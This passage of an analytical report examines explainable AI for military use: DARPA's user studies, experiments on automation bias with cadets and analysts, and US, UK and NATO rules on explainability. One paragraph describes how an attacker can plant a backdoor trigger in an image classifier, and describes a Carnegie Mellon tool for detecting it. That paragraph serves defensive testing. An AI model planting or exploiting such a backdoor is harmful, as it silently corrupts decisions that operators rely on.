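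The studies are good evidence of what officers found useful and frustrating, but weaker evidence of the quality of the plans, because surveys and interviews record people's impressions. An officer may enjoy discussing ideas with a language model and still produce a worse plan.

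## What explanations do to operators' decisions

An operator can like an explanation, believe she understands it, and still make a worse decision after reading it. The Swedish planning studies recorded officers' opinions of a tool. To test whether explanations improve decisions, an experiment must score the decisions people make with explanations and compare them with decisions made without them.

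### How DARPA tested explanations

DARPA's evaluators gave the developer teams a template with four experimental conditions, which Gunning and Aha list:

- **Without explanation:** people do a task with the explainable system, but it shows them no reasons.
- **With explanation:** the system explains every recommendation, decision and action.
- **Partial explanation:** the system leaves out parts of the explanation, so that researchers can see which parts matter.
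- **Control:** people do the task with a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

Testing an explainable system against both a black-box control and the same explainable system with its explanations hidden separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of changing the model. Suppose operators get 80% of cases right with the control, 76% with the explainable system when it hides its explanations, and 82% when it shows them. The explanations add six percentage points, but changing the model loses four, so a buyer who chooses the explainable system over the black box gains only two. A team that skipped the control condition would report a gain of six points.

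The teams also had to measure four things about the user. Satisfaction is the user's own rating of how clear and useful the explanation is. Understanding, which psychologists call the user's mental model, is the ability to predict what the system will do in a new situation. Task performance is how well the user does the job. Appropriate trust is knowing when to rely on the system. DARPA gave extra credit if users could also find and correct the system's errors.

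The programme's psychology team expected a good explanation to improve the user's understanding, which would in turn improve performance and replace the user's initial trust or mistrust with appropriate trust. But a user can understand a system well without getting better at the task. In one study, radiologists saw example scans that explained how software detected a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. They were better at predicting the software's answer than at telling whether the patient had the condition.

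DARPA had planned to test every team on one of two common problems, but the evaluators decided they would learn more from a wider range of tasks. The Naval Research Laboratory instead scored the design of each user study, including its task, participants, hypotheses and analysis. This probably improved the individual studies, but nobody could rank the explanation methods against one another.

### What the programme's user studies found

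About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other roughly 10,800 worked alone, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The total covers many separate experiments, so no single finding is based on all the participants.

Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that did not. This is the least useful of the main findings for a military buyer, because people may also prefer an explanation that misleads them.

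Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. An analyst who can recognise a truck at a glance gains nothing from a heat map of it. Demonstrations on clear images could therefore mislead a buyer by making a good explanation method look useless or a poor one look harmless.

Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and they were particularly valuable in unusual cases. When the AI is right, an operator can succeed by accepting its answer, so an explanation adds little. When it is wrong, an explanation might reveal the mistake, for example by showing that the software based the label "tank" on the road. This works only if explanations of wrong answers look different from explanations of right ones, but heat maps often look similar in both cases.

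The effort of interpreting an explanation could reduce performance. Suppose an analyst takes 30 seconds to classify each image and gets 80% right. In an hour she classifies 120 images, 96 of them correctly. If an explanation raises her accuracy to 88% but each image now takes 40 seconds, she classifies 90 images and gets about 79 right, which is about 17 fewer correct classifications in the hour. Whether the added accuracy is worth the extra time depends on whether the remaining images can wait.

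Turek also noted that the measures can change over time. An operator's trust after an hour with a new system may be a poor predictor of her trust after a month, when she has seen it fail. Turek gave no effect sizes for these findings, so they indicate when explanations are likely to help but not by how much.

### Making explanations easier to use

In an experiment with 34 nautical navigators, more detail about an autonomous system's decisions, plans, reasoning and inputs improved their awareness of the situation without increasing their mental workload. The navigators interpreted the output of a system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations, with four levels of detail. The extra detail may have been easier to absorb because navigators already know how to read a traffic picture.

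The easiest explanation to read is not necessarily the one people trust most. *Designing for Confidence* (Karran, Demazure and colleagues, 2022) compared three styles of heat map, from detailed but cluttered maps of individual pixels to simpler maps with clear outlines. In an online experiment with 206 people, the cluttered maps had a positive effect on trust, although the researchers had expected the clear ones to give people more confidence in the AI. Trust also depended on whether the map lay on top of the image or beside it. A second experiment used pupil size to estimate the mental effort of 19 people, and effort alone did not explain the link between confidence and trust.

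This is mildly encouraging, because the cluttered maps were also more faithful in this study. But the experiments measured people's confidence in the AI, and an operator can be confident in a system that is wrong.

Australian defence money has paid for several experiments on explanations in planning. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* describes experiments in which people allocated resources with help from an AI planning agent. The researchers designed the agent's explanations for military commanders and based them on theories of how people understand complex situations. People who received explanations performed better and trusted the agent more than those who received none. This result supports explanations in general, but the university's summary omits the number of participants and the size of the improvement, so a buyer can't judge from it whether explanations are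 worth the cost. The work led to a three-year project on complex maritime scenarios, in which intelligence analysts have to judge both a decision and the information behind it.

A related experiment, also with funding from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, compared two ways of presenting an agent's explanation (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020, *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*). People supervised several simulated vehicles with help from an agent that proposed courses of action. Some had to step through the agent's explanation in a fixed order, while others could ask for the parts they wanted. Being able to ask increased trust, and performance stayed the same or improved. Because the experiment compared two ways of explaining, it does not show whether either is better than no explanation.

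Giving explanations only on request helps when time is short, because an operator can skip what she already knows, but an operator who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for one.

### Security analysts and four kinds of explanation

The work of a cybersecurity analyst is much like that of an intelligence analyst. Cybersecurity analysts sort through a stream of machine-generated alerts, most of which may be harmless, and quickly decide which to pursue. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation to 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in computer security.

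The first way showed only a confidence score, as a bar or a colour. The second gave two or three sentences of reasons. The third was a counterfactual, which described what would change the recommendation. For example, an alert would get a lower priority if its source address were not on a list of known threats. Some counterfactuals had sliders for trying other values. The fourth was a hybrid that showed a confidence bar and let the user open written reasons.

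Every participant used all four, in varying order, and classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Two senior analysts had decided the correct classifications beforehand.

| Explanation | Correct | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
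| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The counterfactual explanation produced far more correct answers than the confidence score alone, but people found it the hardest to use. It also took 4.5 seconds longer per alert than written reasons, which would add 75 minutes over 1,000 alerts. The hybrid took less effort than the counterfactual and was four points more accurate, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the main reason to prefer the hybrid is its lower workload.

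These differences come from few decisions. With 24 people and four alerts each, every explanation style has 96 answers, and the 17-point gap between the best and worst is a difference of about 16 answers. The experiment also did not test analysts without an explanation. The confidence score comes closest to that condition, but analysts can already use it to judge how far to rely on the AI.

The scores in the trust column come from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a higher score means more trust, not necessarily better-placed trust, although Rajhans calls the measure "trust calibration". Testing calibration would require separate results for alerts the AI got right and alerts it got wrong, but the study doesn't report these or the AI's own accuracy. Changed answers don't necessarily indicate better decisions either, because a person can change a right answer to a wrong one. According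 to the study, novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, but it gives no accuracy figures for novices alone.

Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and calls the design advice preliminary because the sample was small. The advice to show a short explanation first and more on request is consistent with the Australian result, although the two experiments used different tasks.

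### When people accept more wrong answers too

Overall accuracy can rise even as the most dangerous kind of mistake becomes more common. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, and gets 900 right. An operator accepts or rejects each answer. Rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, since there are only two options.

Without explanations, the operator accepts 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Explanations make the AI more persuasive, and these figures rise to 97% and 85%:

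| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, operator accepts | 855 | 873 |
| AI right, operator rejects | 45 | 27 |
| AI wrong, operator accepts | 70 | 85 |
| AI wrong, operator rejects | 30 | 15 |
| Correct final decisions | 885 (88.5%) | 888 (88.8%) |

Joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, rises by 0.3 percentage points. A contractor could truthfully report that explanations improved decisions and increased trust. But the operator now catches 15 of the AI's 100 errors instead of 30, and catching errors is a major reason to have an operator.

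With explanations, the operator rejects 18 fewer right answers but accepts 15 more wrong ones. The explanations therefore make things worse overall if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.2 times (18 divided by 15) as much harm as rejecting a right one.

The gain also depends on how accurate the AI is. If p is the share of its answers that are right, a the share of right answers the operator accepts, and w the share of wrong answers she accepts, then

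joint accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

Given the same changes in the operator's behaviour, explanations improve joint accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 88% of the time. If unfamiliar terrain cut its accuracy to 80%, joint accuracy would fall by 1.4 points. An explanation that helped slightly in testing could therefore do harm in the field, even if operators reacted to it in the same way.

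In both columns, the operator and the AI together are less accurate than the AI alone, which is right 90% of the time. Without explanations, the operator corrects 30 errors but introduces 45. A better explanation would help her tell right answers from wrong ones. If she still accepted 95% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones, joint accuracy would be 91.5%. The gap between the two acceptance rates therefore measures appropriate trust. In the table, explanations increase trust but shrink that gap from 25 points to 12.

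### Automation bias in a military task

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated systems. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no warning (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the algorithm is more reliable.

Over-reliance on automated systems and rejection of their correct output have both featured in fatal military accidents. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of the American Patriot air defence missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings made the accidents more likely. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin,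 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied reliance on AI in a simple military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised on five aircraft, then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more, some partly hidden. After each answer, most received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

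People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. The estimated chance was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often when they had done well during practice.

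These figures combine right and wrong advice, so a low rate of changing answers could mean good judgement or stubbornness. Participants got only about 53% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, and someone with that accuracy could reasonably follow advice from a well-tested system. The participants were members of the public, and trained operators would have more reason to trust their own judgement.

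Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin therefore repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, where participants could check the advice themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

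Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is generally sensible, though in this experiment the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. The cadets' behaviour suggests that an honest summary of a system's test record could influence operators without any explanation of its reasoning.

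In their other main result, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that the cadets' training had not reduced algorithm aversion. But they calculated the cadets' figure from 516 trials, which is about the number of easier trials in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4 of the 9 conditions ≈ 524). The total therefore probably includes trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a correct first answer may count as having rejected the advice, and the true rate of aversion could be much lower.

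This problem doesn't affect the lower rate of automation bias, because only switches to a wrong answer counted. But the experiment can't show that training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and got 77% of the practice aircraft right, against 52% for the public. The statistical adjustment accounts for these differences only as far as the survey measured them. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a small course bonus, and they took the survey three years after the public did. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

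It probably also mattered that participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. An operator who sees "tank, 0.84" before she has looked at the vehicle has no first answer to defend, so she may follow wrong advice far more often than these cadets did. Asking for her own judgement first might reduce automation bias, though it would add a few seconds per target.

Neither experiment gave participants reasons for the advice, so they can't show whether explanations make automation bias better or worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the most effective remedy is an interface that makes people check the output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Earlier studies also found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose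 accuracy varied, so operators may be less prepared for the consistently accurate systems' mistakes.

### Letting people correct the system

An operator who spots a mistake in an explanation needs some way to act on it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on this problem for DARPA using self-driving cars that accept advice as written rules. The advice can supply real-world knowledge that the car's software failed to learn. Turek reported that the advice made the driving safer and increased users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. The safety improvement matters more, since people might trust a system that accepts their advice even if it drives no better.

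*Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience* (Singh, Miller and Reid, 2021) tested a similar idea in a military setting. Its 24 participants, from backgrounds including defence science and government, supervised several simulated drones photographing unidentified vessels. Software produced a plan, and an intelligence update then added information that the software could not represent. In one task, this was fog over two squares of the map.

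Participants wrote instructions in ordinary English, such as which drone should take the photographs. The researchers translated these into linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen always, eventually, or until something else happens. The software then used the instructions to make a new plan. The new plans had an expected score 10% higher than the originals, a statistically significant improvement.

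The participants contributed information that the software lacked and that an explanation of the original plan could not have supplied. But over time they more often described the result they wanted instead of the steps to take, and the plans from such instructions matched their expectations less closely. Singh and colleagues warn that this could damage trust. The method was also slow. Participants, who had no time limit, usually took 30 to 40 minutes for six tasks, and the researchers needed about another 30 minutes to translate each person's instructions.

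Helping to make a plan can also increase people's trust in it without making them better judges of it. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with conventional planning software. The language model's explanations helped people judge plans more accurately but had little effect on their trust. Letting the model refine its plans showed some potential to increase trust but did not significantly improve people's judgement. The plan's correctness had the strongest influence on both trust and judgement. A staff officer who has revised a plan several times with a language model may therefore feel surer of it than she should.

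The DARPA programme's clearest example of people and explanations outperforming automation involved testers rather than operators. An attacker who can tamper with a classifier's training data can plant a backdoor, so that the classifier works normally until a particular pattern appears in an image and then gives the wrong label. For example, a patch of paint could make it label a launcher as a truck. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss the backdoor because the test images don't contain the patch.

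Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built an interactive tool for finding tampered classifiers. It alters images until the classifier changes its answer, and if the classifier has been tampered with, the alterations can reveal what the trigger looks like. The user picks out a suspicious colour or shape, adds it to other images, and checks whether their labels change. As of September 2020, a person using this tool did better than automated detection systems. The researchers also showed that an approximate copy of the trigger is enough to fool the classifier, so people other than the original attacker could exploit the backdoor. Turek recommended that automated systems pick out suspicious classifiers and people make the final decision.

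The tester can check the explanation by using it to form a guess and then testing that guess on the classifier. An operator choosing among hundreds of targets a day would rarely have time to do this.

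## What military rules require of explanations

Armed forces can ask for an explanation of a single output, such as why the software classified a vehicle as a tank. They can also ask for documentation of how engineers built the system and what data they trained it on, or for test evidence of how often it is right under stated conditions. Assurance, which means building justified confidence in a system as a whole, relies mainly on documentation and tests. Official texts often use words like "transparent" and "understandable" without specifying which of the three they refer to.

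### Explaining an output and assuring a system

Suppose a buyer wants to be 95% confident that a recognition system mislabels fewer than 1% of vehicles. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of n independent tests without a mistake would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so the buyer would need 299 tests in a row without a mistake. Showing an error rate below 0.1% would take 2,995. Both figures hold only if the test vehicles and conditions resemble those in war.

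At the pace of about 340 targets a day seen in the war with Iran, an error rate of 1% would still produce three or four wrong labels a day, and tests could not identify which ones. Explanations might help an operator find these errors, but a buyer could not use them to determine how common the errors are. An armed force may therefore need both tests and explanations, and a rule that requires only one does not ensure that it gets the other.

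### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, requiring it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and its development and operation, and that its methods, data sources and design documents can be audited. This principle requires documentation and trained staff, but a system could meet it without explaining any individual output.

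The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) applies these principles to weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. The technology and data behind both must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

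This wording requires that staff be able to explain the technology, not that the software generate its own explanations. An engineer who can describe a network's design, training data and known failures might satisfy the clause even if nobody could say why the network mistook a particular truck for a tank. The directive also requires only "appropriate" technologies of this kind, in keeping with the possible consequences of a failure.

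Trained operators must be able to readily understand the system's interface, which must give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display that reads "tracking two targets, waiting for approval" could meet the feedback requirement without explaining why the system chose those targets.

The directive is much more detailed about testing. Programmes must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unexpected behaviour, and test again after changes. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised defences against incoming missiles. Before fielding, the officials check the test results, the operators' training, the interface, the legal review and consistency with the ethical principles. Explanations are not a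 separate item on their list. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy software with new data. This is useful when an enemy changes tactics, but explanations made before retraining, such as heat maps, describe a model that the armed force no longer uses.

None of these requirements specifies a pass mark. The tests must give "sufficient confidence", and programmes must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". The directive leaves senior officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability and to turn the ethical principles into "concrete, testable requirements". Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision clarified the earlier policy without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons.

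The directive applies only to weapon systems. It counts identifying and prioritising targets as semi-autonomous functions when a weapon system performs them, but separate software that recommends targets to a commander may fall outside its scope. The explainability clause could then cover a homing missile but not the software that proposed its target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software behind the whole sequence from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

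### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. Two weeks after the deadline, Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, still cited the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's rule. The 2023 version therefore seems to have remained in force past the deadline, but whether it was still in force in December is less certain.

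The new policy memorandum requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not mention explainability, transparency or traceability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, and steerability as the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards a set of objectives. A black box could meet all four requirements if it performed well in tests and its users could direct and correct it.

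The Pentagon could thus drop the explainability clause from the directive without contradicting the memorandum, but it doesn't have to. The memorandum withdrew National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy on AI in national security, along with its guidance. It also called for standardised testing methods by early October. These could finally include measurable standards, but for the performance of AI systems rather than the quality of explanations.

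Some members of Congress worry that the rewrite will weaken testing. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. A defence bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. These provisions would help Congress learn more about how the weapons fail, but would not give operators reasons for a system's output.

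### Britain's principle of understanding

British policy goes further than the American directive because it mentions outputs. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, requires that relevant people appropriately understand AI systems "and their outputs". Developers must design systems to make this understanding possible. Unlike the American directive, the policy covers decision support and intelligence software as well as weapons.

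However, "appropriately" is open to wide interpretation. AI Knowledge Tree's *The UK's AI Principles*, part of a training tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, takes the principle to include transparency, explainability and training suited to the context. A project might therefore explain each output, or mainly train its operators to recognise the conditions in which the system fails.

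Some of the more specific rules are about checking outputs without looking inside the model. When AI gives an operator advice, the project team should identify other sources of the same information and where they come from. An officer who sees the label "tank" on a radar image could then compare it with drone video to help her judge whether the label is right, even without knowing what the network relied on.

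Documents and images made with AI must be labelled as such. For high-risk products, the person responsible for the risk should also have access to information on how the AI was developed, used and assured. The policy warns that AI can behave in "unpredictable and opaque" ways, so teams have to weigh it against existing technology. If a component carries major risk, they should record why they chose AI.

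The ministry deliberately provides no scale of dependability. Confidence in a system must match how much people rely on it, and the person responsible for the risk judges whether the evidence is good enough. If a system cannot meet a requirement, the team can adapt the requirement after assessing the added risk. This flexibility suits a policy that covers everything from personnel software to autonomous vehicles, but two teams could reach different decisions from the same evidence.

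JSP 936 was still in use in 2026, when the UK's Defence AI Centre published a handbook to help developers and suppliers follow it, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The ministry had promised to review the policy at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. According to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it contains firmer standards.

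In *Britain's military AI revolution*, a review for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. The toolkit is unpublished, which gives some support to the complaint about secrecy but does not show that the safeguards are weak, because an unpublished standard could be strict.

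### NATO, India and the European Defence Agency

In 2021, NATO adopted "explainability and traceability" as one of its principles for the responsible use of AI, and it kept the principle when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. The principle requires applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures, and it requires NATO or its members to verify and validate them. Despite the principle's name, most of these requirements concern documentation and testing.

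In October 2024, India's armed forces introduced a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in May 2025. Its recommendations to European governments are not binding.

The American, British and NATO texts compare as follows:

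| Text | Reasons for single outputs | Documentation | Test evidence | Numerical standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle (2020) | Not required | Required | Under the "reliable" principle | None |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Not explicitly required | Required | Required in detail | None |
| US NSPM-11 (2026) | Not required | Not specified | Required | None |
| UK JSP 936, Part 1 (2024) | Outputs must be "appropriately understood" | Required, in proportion to risk | Required | None |
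| NATO principle (2021) | Not explicitly required | Required | Required | None |

A contractor that attaches a heat map to every detection could claim to support any of these principles, and none of the texts sets a minimum for how faithful the map must be. A rule could set one by requiring, for example, that operators in a trial reject a certain share of the system's wrong answers while still accepting most of its right ones.

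### The Red Cross's case

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called on governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its argument starts from the fact that the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

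The laws of war require commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders cannot make that judgment about a weapon whose effects they cannot foresee, and they would also struggle to account for the result afterwards.

The ICRC's test applies to the weapon's effects, so it does not require anyone to follow every calculation in a neural network. A commander might predict a black-box system's effects well enough to meet the test if it operated against warships on the open sea for ten minutes. The same software could fail if it searched a city for a week.

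It is harder to say whether anyone can predict a weapon's effects without knowing what its software relies on. A network that relies on the background, as some radar networks do, could pass its tests and still fail in a new place. Testers could use an explanation to spot this, which is a good reason to want explanations during development, though it does not show that operators need them in battle.

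### Wood's objection

The philosopher Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that people overestimate what explanations can do for the users of military AI. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radio signals typical of radar stations and jammers, and a close-in defence gun classifies incoming objects mainly by speed and heading. A soldier who knows when such a weapon works and when it fails can use it responsibly without further explanation.

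Wood adds that most military systems that do use AI are simple enough to understand, and that opaque ones often do jobs in which ethically serious mistakes are unlikely, such as dogfights between fighter jets. He therefore argues that explainable AI plays little role in current military systems.

He also makes an argument about more advanced systems that doesn't depend on this premise. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. Its designers could try to explain its likely decisions in advance, but a list that covered every angle, temperature and kind of lighting would be too long to use, and a shorter one would leave out some of these conditions.

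When a person supervises the weapon, a short explanation may omit the factor that caused a mistake, while a full one may take too long to read. Commanders may also conclude from explanations that anyone with general training can operate the system. Wood thinks operators should instead train closely with the particular system they will use until they can predict its behaviour. He compares this to working with animals in combat, where a dog handler can learn when a dog is likely to make a mistake without knowing how its brain works.

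Wood still sees explanations as valuable to the engineers who design systems and investigate their failures. He and the ICRC both want people to be able to predict what a weapon will do, but he thinks prediction can be enough without an explanation.

### Wood's premise in 2026

The premise still fits many missiles and defensive guns, but not military AI as a whole in 2026. The Maven Smart System, which helps select targets, now includes large language models. Wood was writing mainly about autonomous weapons. If "military systems" also includes software that advises people, the premise was already too narrow when Wood's article appeared, because Project Maven had begun using machine learning on drone video years earlier.

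The exception for air combat is also weaker than it was, because the US Air Force's new uncrewed jets practise tactics beyond visual range, where a pilot cannot identify another aircraft by sight. The Patriot accidents and the shooting down of the Iranian airliner involved missiles fired from the ground and from a ship, but these cases show that forces can misidentify aircraft with deadly results.

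The Pentagon wants many more autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for a new four-star headquarters to unite the military's scattered drone efforts, with an initial capability by October 2027. Not all of these drones will contain a black-box model, since a person can fly one remotely, but steering many at once would be difficult without more autonomy.

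Wood's doubts about operators are better supported than his premise. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, in testimony quoted by Oliverio. An explanation that takes a minute to read would not help an operator who has ten seconds, but the West Point experiment suggested that knowing the system's test record might.

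On the other hand, DARPA's programme found that explanations helped people most when the AI was wrong, which is when an operator most needs help. Someone familiar with a system may also not know what it leaves out. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, their introduction to a special issue of the Australian Army Journal, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic warn that AI may shape which options people identify and how quickly they must decide. An officer could know a targeting tool well and still never learn about a safer option it ranked too low to display. An explanation of the top recommendation would not reveal that option either.

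Wood's alternative also depends on operators having time to become familiar with one system. An operator who had learned where Maven's language model tended to fail would have had to start again when the Pentagon replaced that model.

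## Whether interpretability costs accuracy

DARPA used a chart of machine-learning methods to illustrate the problem it wanted to solve. The chart plotted learning performance, such as predictive accuracy, against explainability. Deep learning rated high on performance and low on explainability, and decision trees rated the opposite way. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and several statistical methods fell in between. Gunning and Aha wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability.

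The chart plotted no measurements. DARPA marked it "notional", put no numbers on the axes and named no dataset on which anyone had compared the methods, so a buyer cannot use it to work out how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a readable model. DARPA also thought research could reduce the trade-off. A slide from its 2017 update contrasts "Today" with "Tomorrow" and lists the goal as more explainable models that still perform well.

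### What a buyer might give up

Making a military system interpretable could reduce its predictive accuracy, increase its computing time or worsen the joint performance of operator and system. It can worsen one of these while improving another.

The operator in the earlier example accepts 95% of a system's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. With a black box that is right 90% of the time, 88.5% of her final decisions are correct. Suppose an interpretable model is right only 88% of the time, but its mistakes are easier to spot, so she accepts only 40% of them. Her final decisions are then correct 90.8% of the time.

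A post-hoc explanation cannot lower predictive accuracy, because it leaves the model unchanged. But it takes computing time and may not be faithful to the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by Rudin (2018), argues that such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere. An explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so nobody would need the black box. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which ones.

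This argument works well against simple substitutes for a black box, such as a decision tree that copies a network. It is weaker against limited statements of fact. For example, the statement that covering the turret lowers the score for "tank" by 0.50 can be exactly true of the model for that image and that cover, even though it is incomplete and an operator may read too much into it.

Interpretable models can also take more computing to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found an "interpretability tax": methods that explicitly search for a small, simple structure took significantly longer to train. Rudin's explanation is that a developer who insists on a short rule list has to solve a harder search problem than one who accepts any network that fits the data. The extra training time is spent once, whereas a slow heat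 map adds time for every image.

### Why a restricted model can be more accurate

Whether an interpretable model loses accuracy depends partly on how much training data there is. Statisticians divide the error of a trained model into two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is what would remain if the developer found the best possible model of the permitted type. Estimation error is the extra error that arises because the developer has to choose a model using limited data. (The sum leaves out mistakes that no model could avoid, such as confusing two vehicles that look identical in the image.)

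Requiring a model to be readable rules out some candidate models, so approximation error, the error of the best candidate, stays the same or rises. Estimation error, the extra error from choosing a candidate using limited data, often falls because fewer candidates can fit the training data by luck. For example, a flexible network trained on only 50 pictures might separate tanks from trucks by the brightness of the sky, which a model restricted to turrets, tracks and cargo beds cannot use.

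These invented figures show how the better choice can change:

| Training data | Model | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Black box | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Little | Interpretable | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| Much | Black box | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Much | Interpretable | 5% | 0.3% | 5.3% |

If estimation error is inversely proportional to the amount of data, "much" here means about six times as many images as "little". The models would be equal, at 6.5% each, with only a third more images than at the start. A chart that gives each method a single position cannot show how the comparison changes with the amount of data.

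Military datasets are often small. The 11-target version of MSTAR has only 3,112 training images, and an armed force may have just a handful of pictures of an enemy's newest launcher. In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) used infrared video of military vehicles and warned that neighbouring frames are highly correlated. Thousands of video frames may therefore contain much less information than thousands of separate photographs.

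This seems to favour interpretable models, but developers can reduce a black box's estimation error without more military data. Mital and colleagues took a detector already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs and trained it further on the infrared images. Model size is also a poor guide to estimation error. Among Sandia's six radar networks, the two largest were the most accurate.

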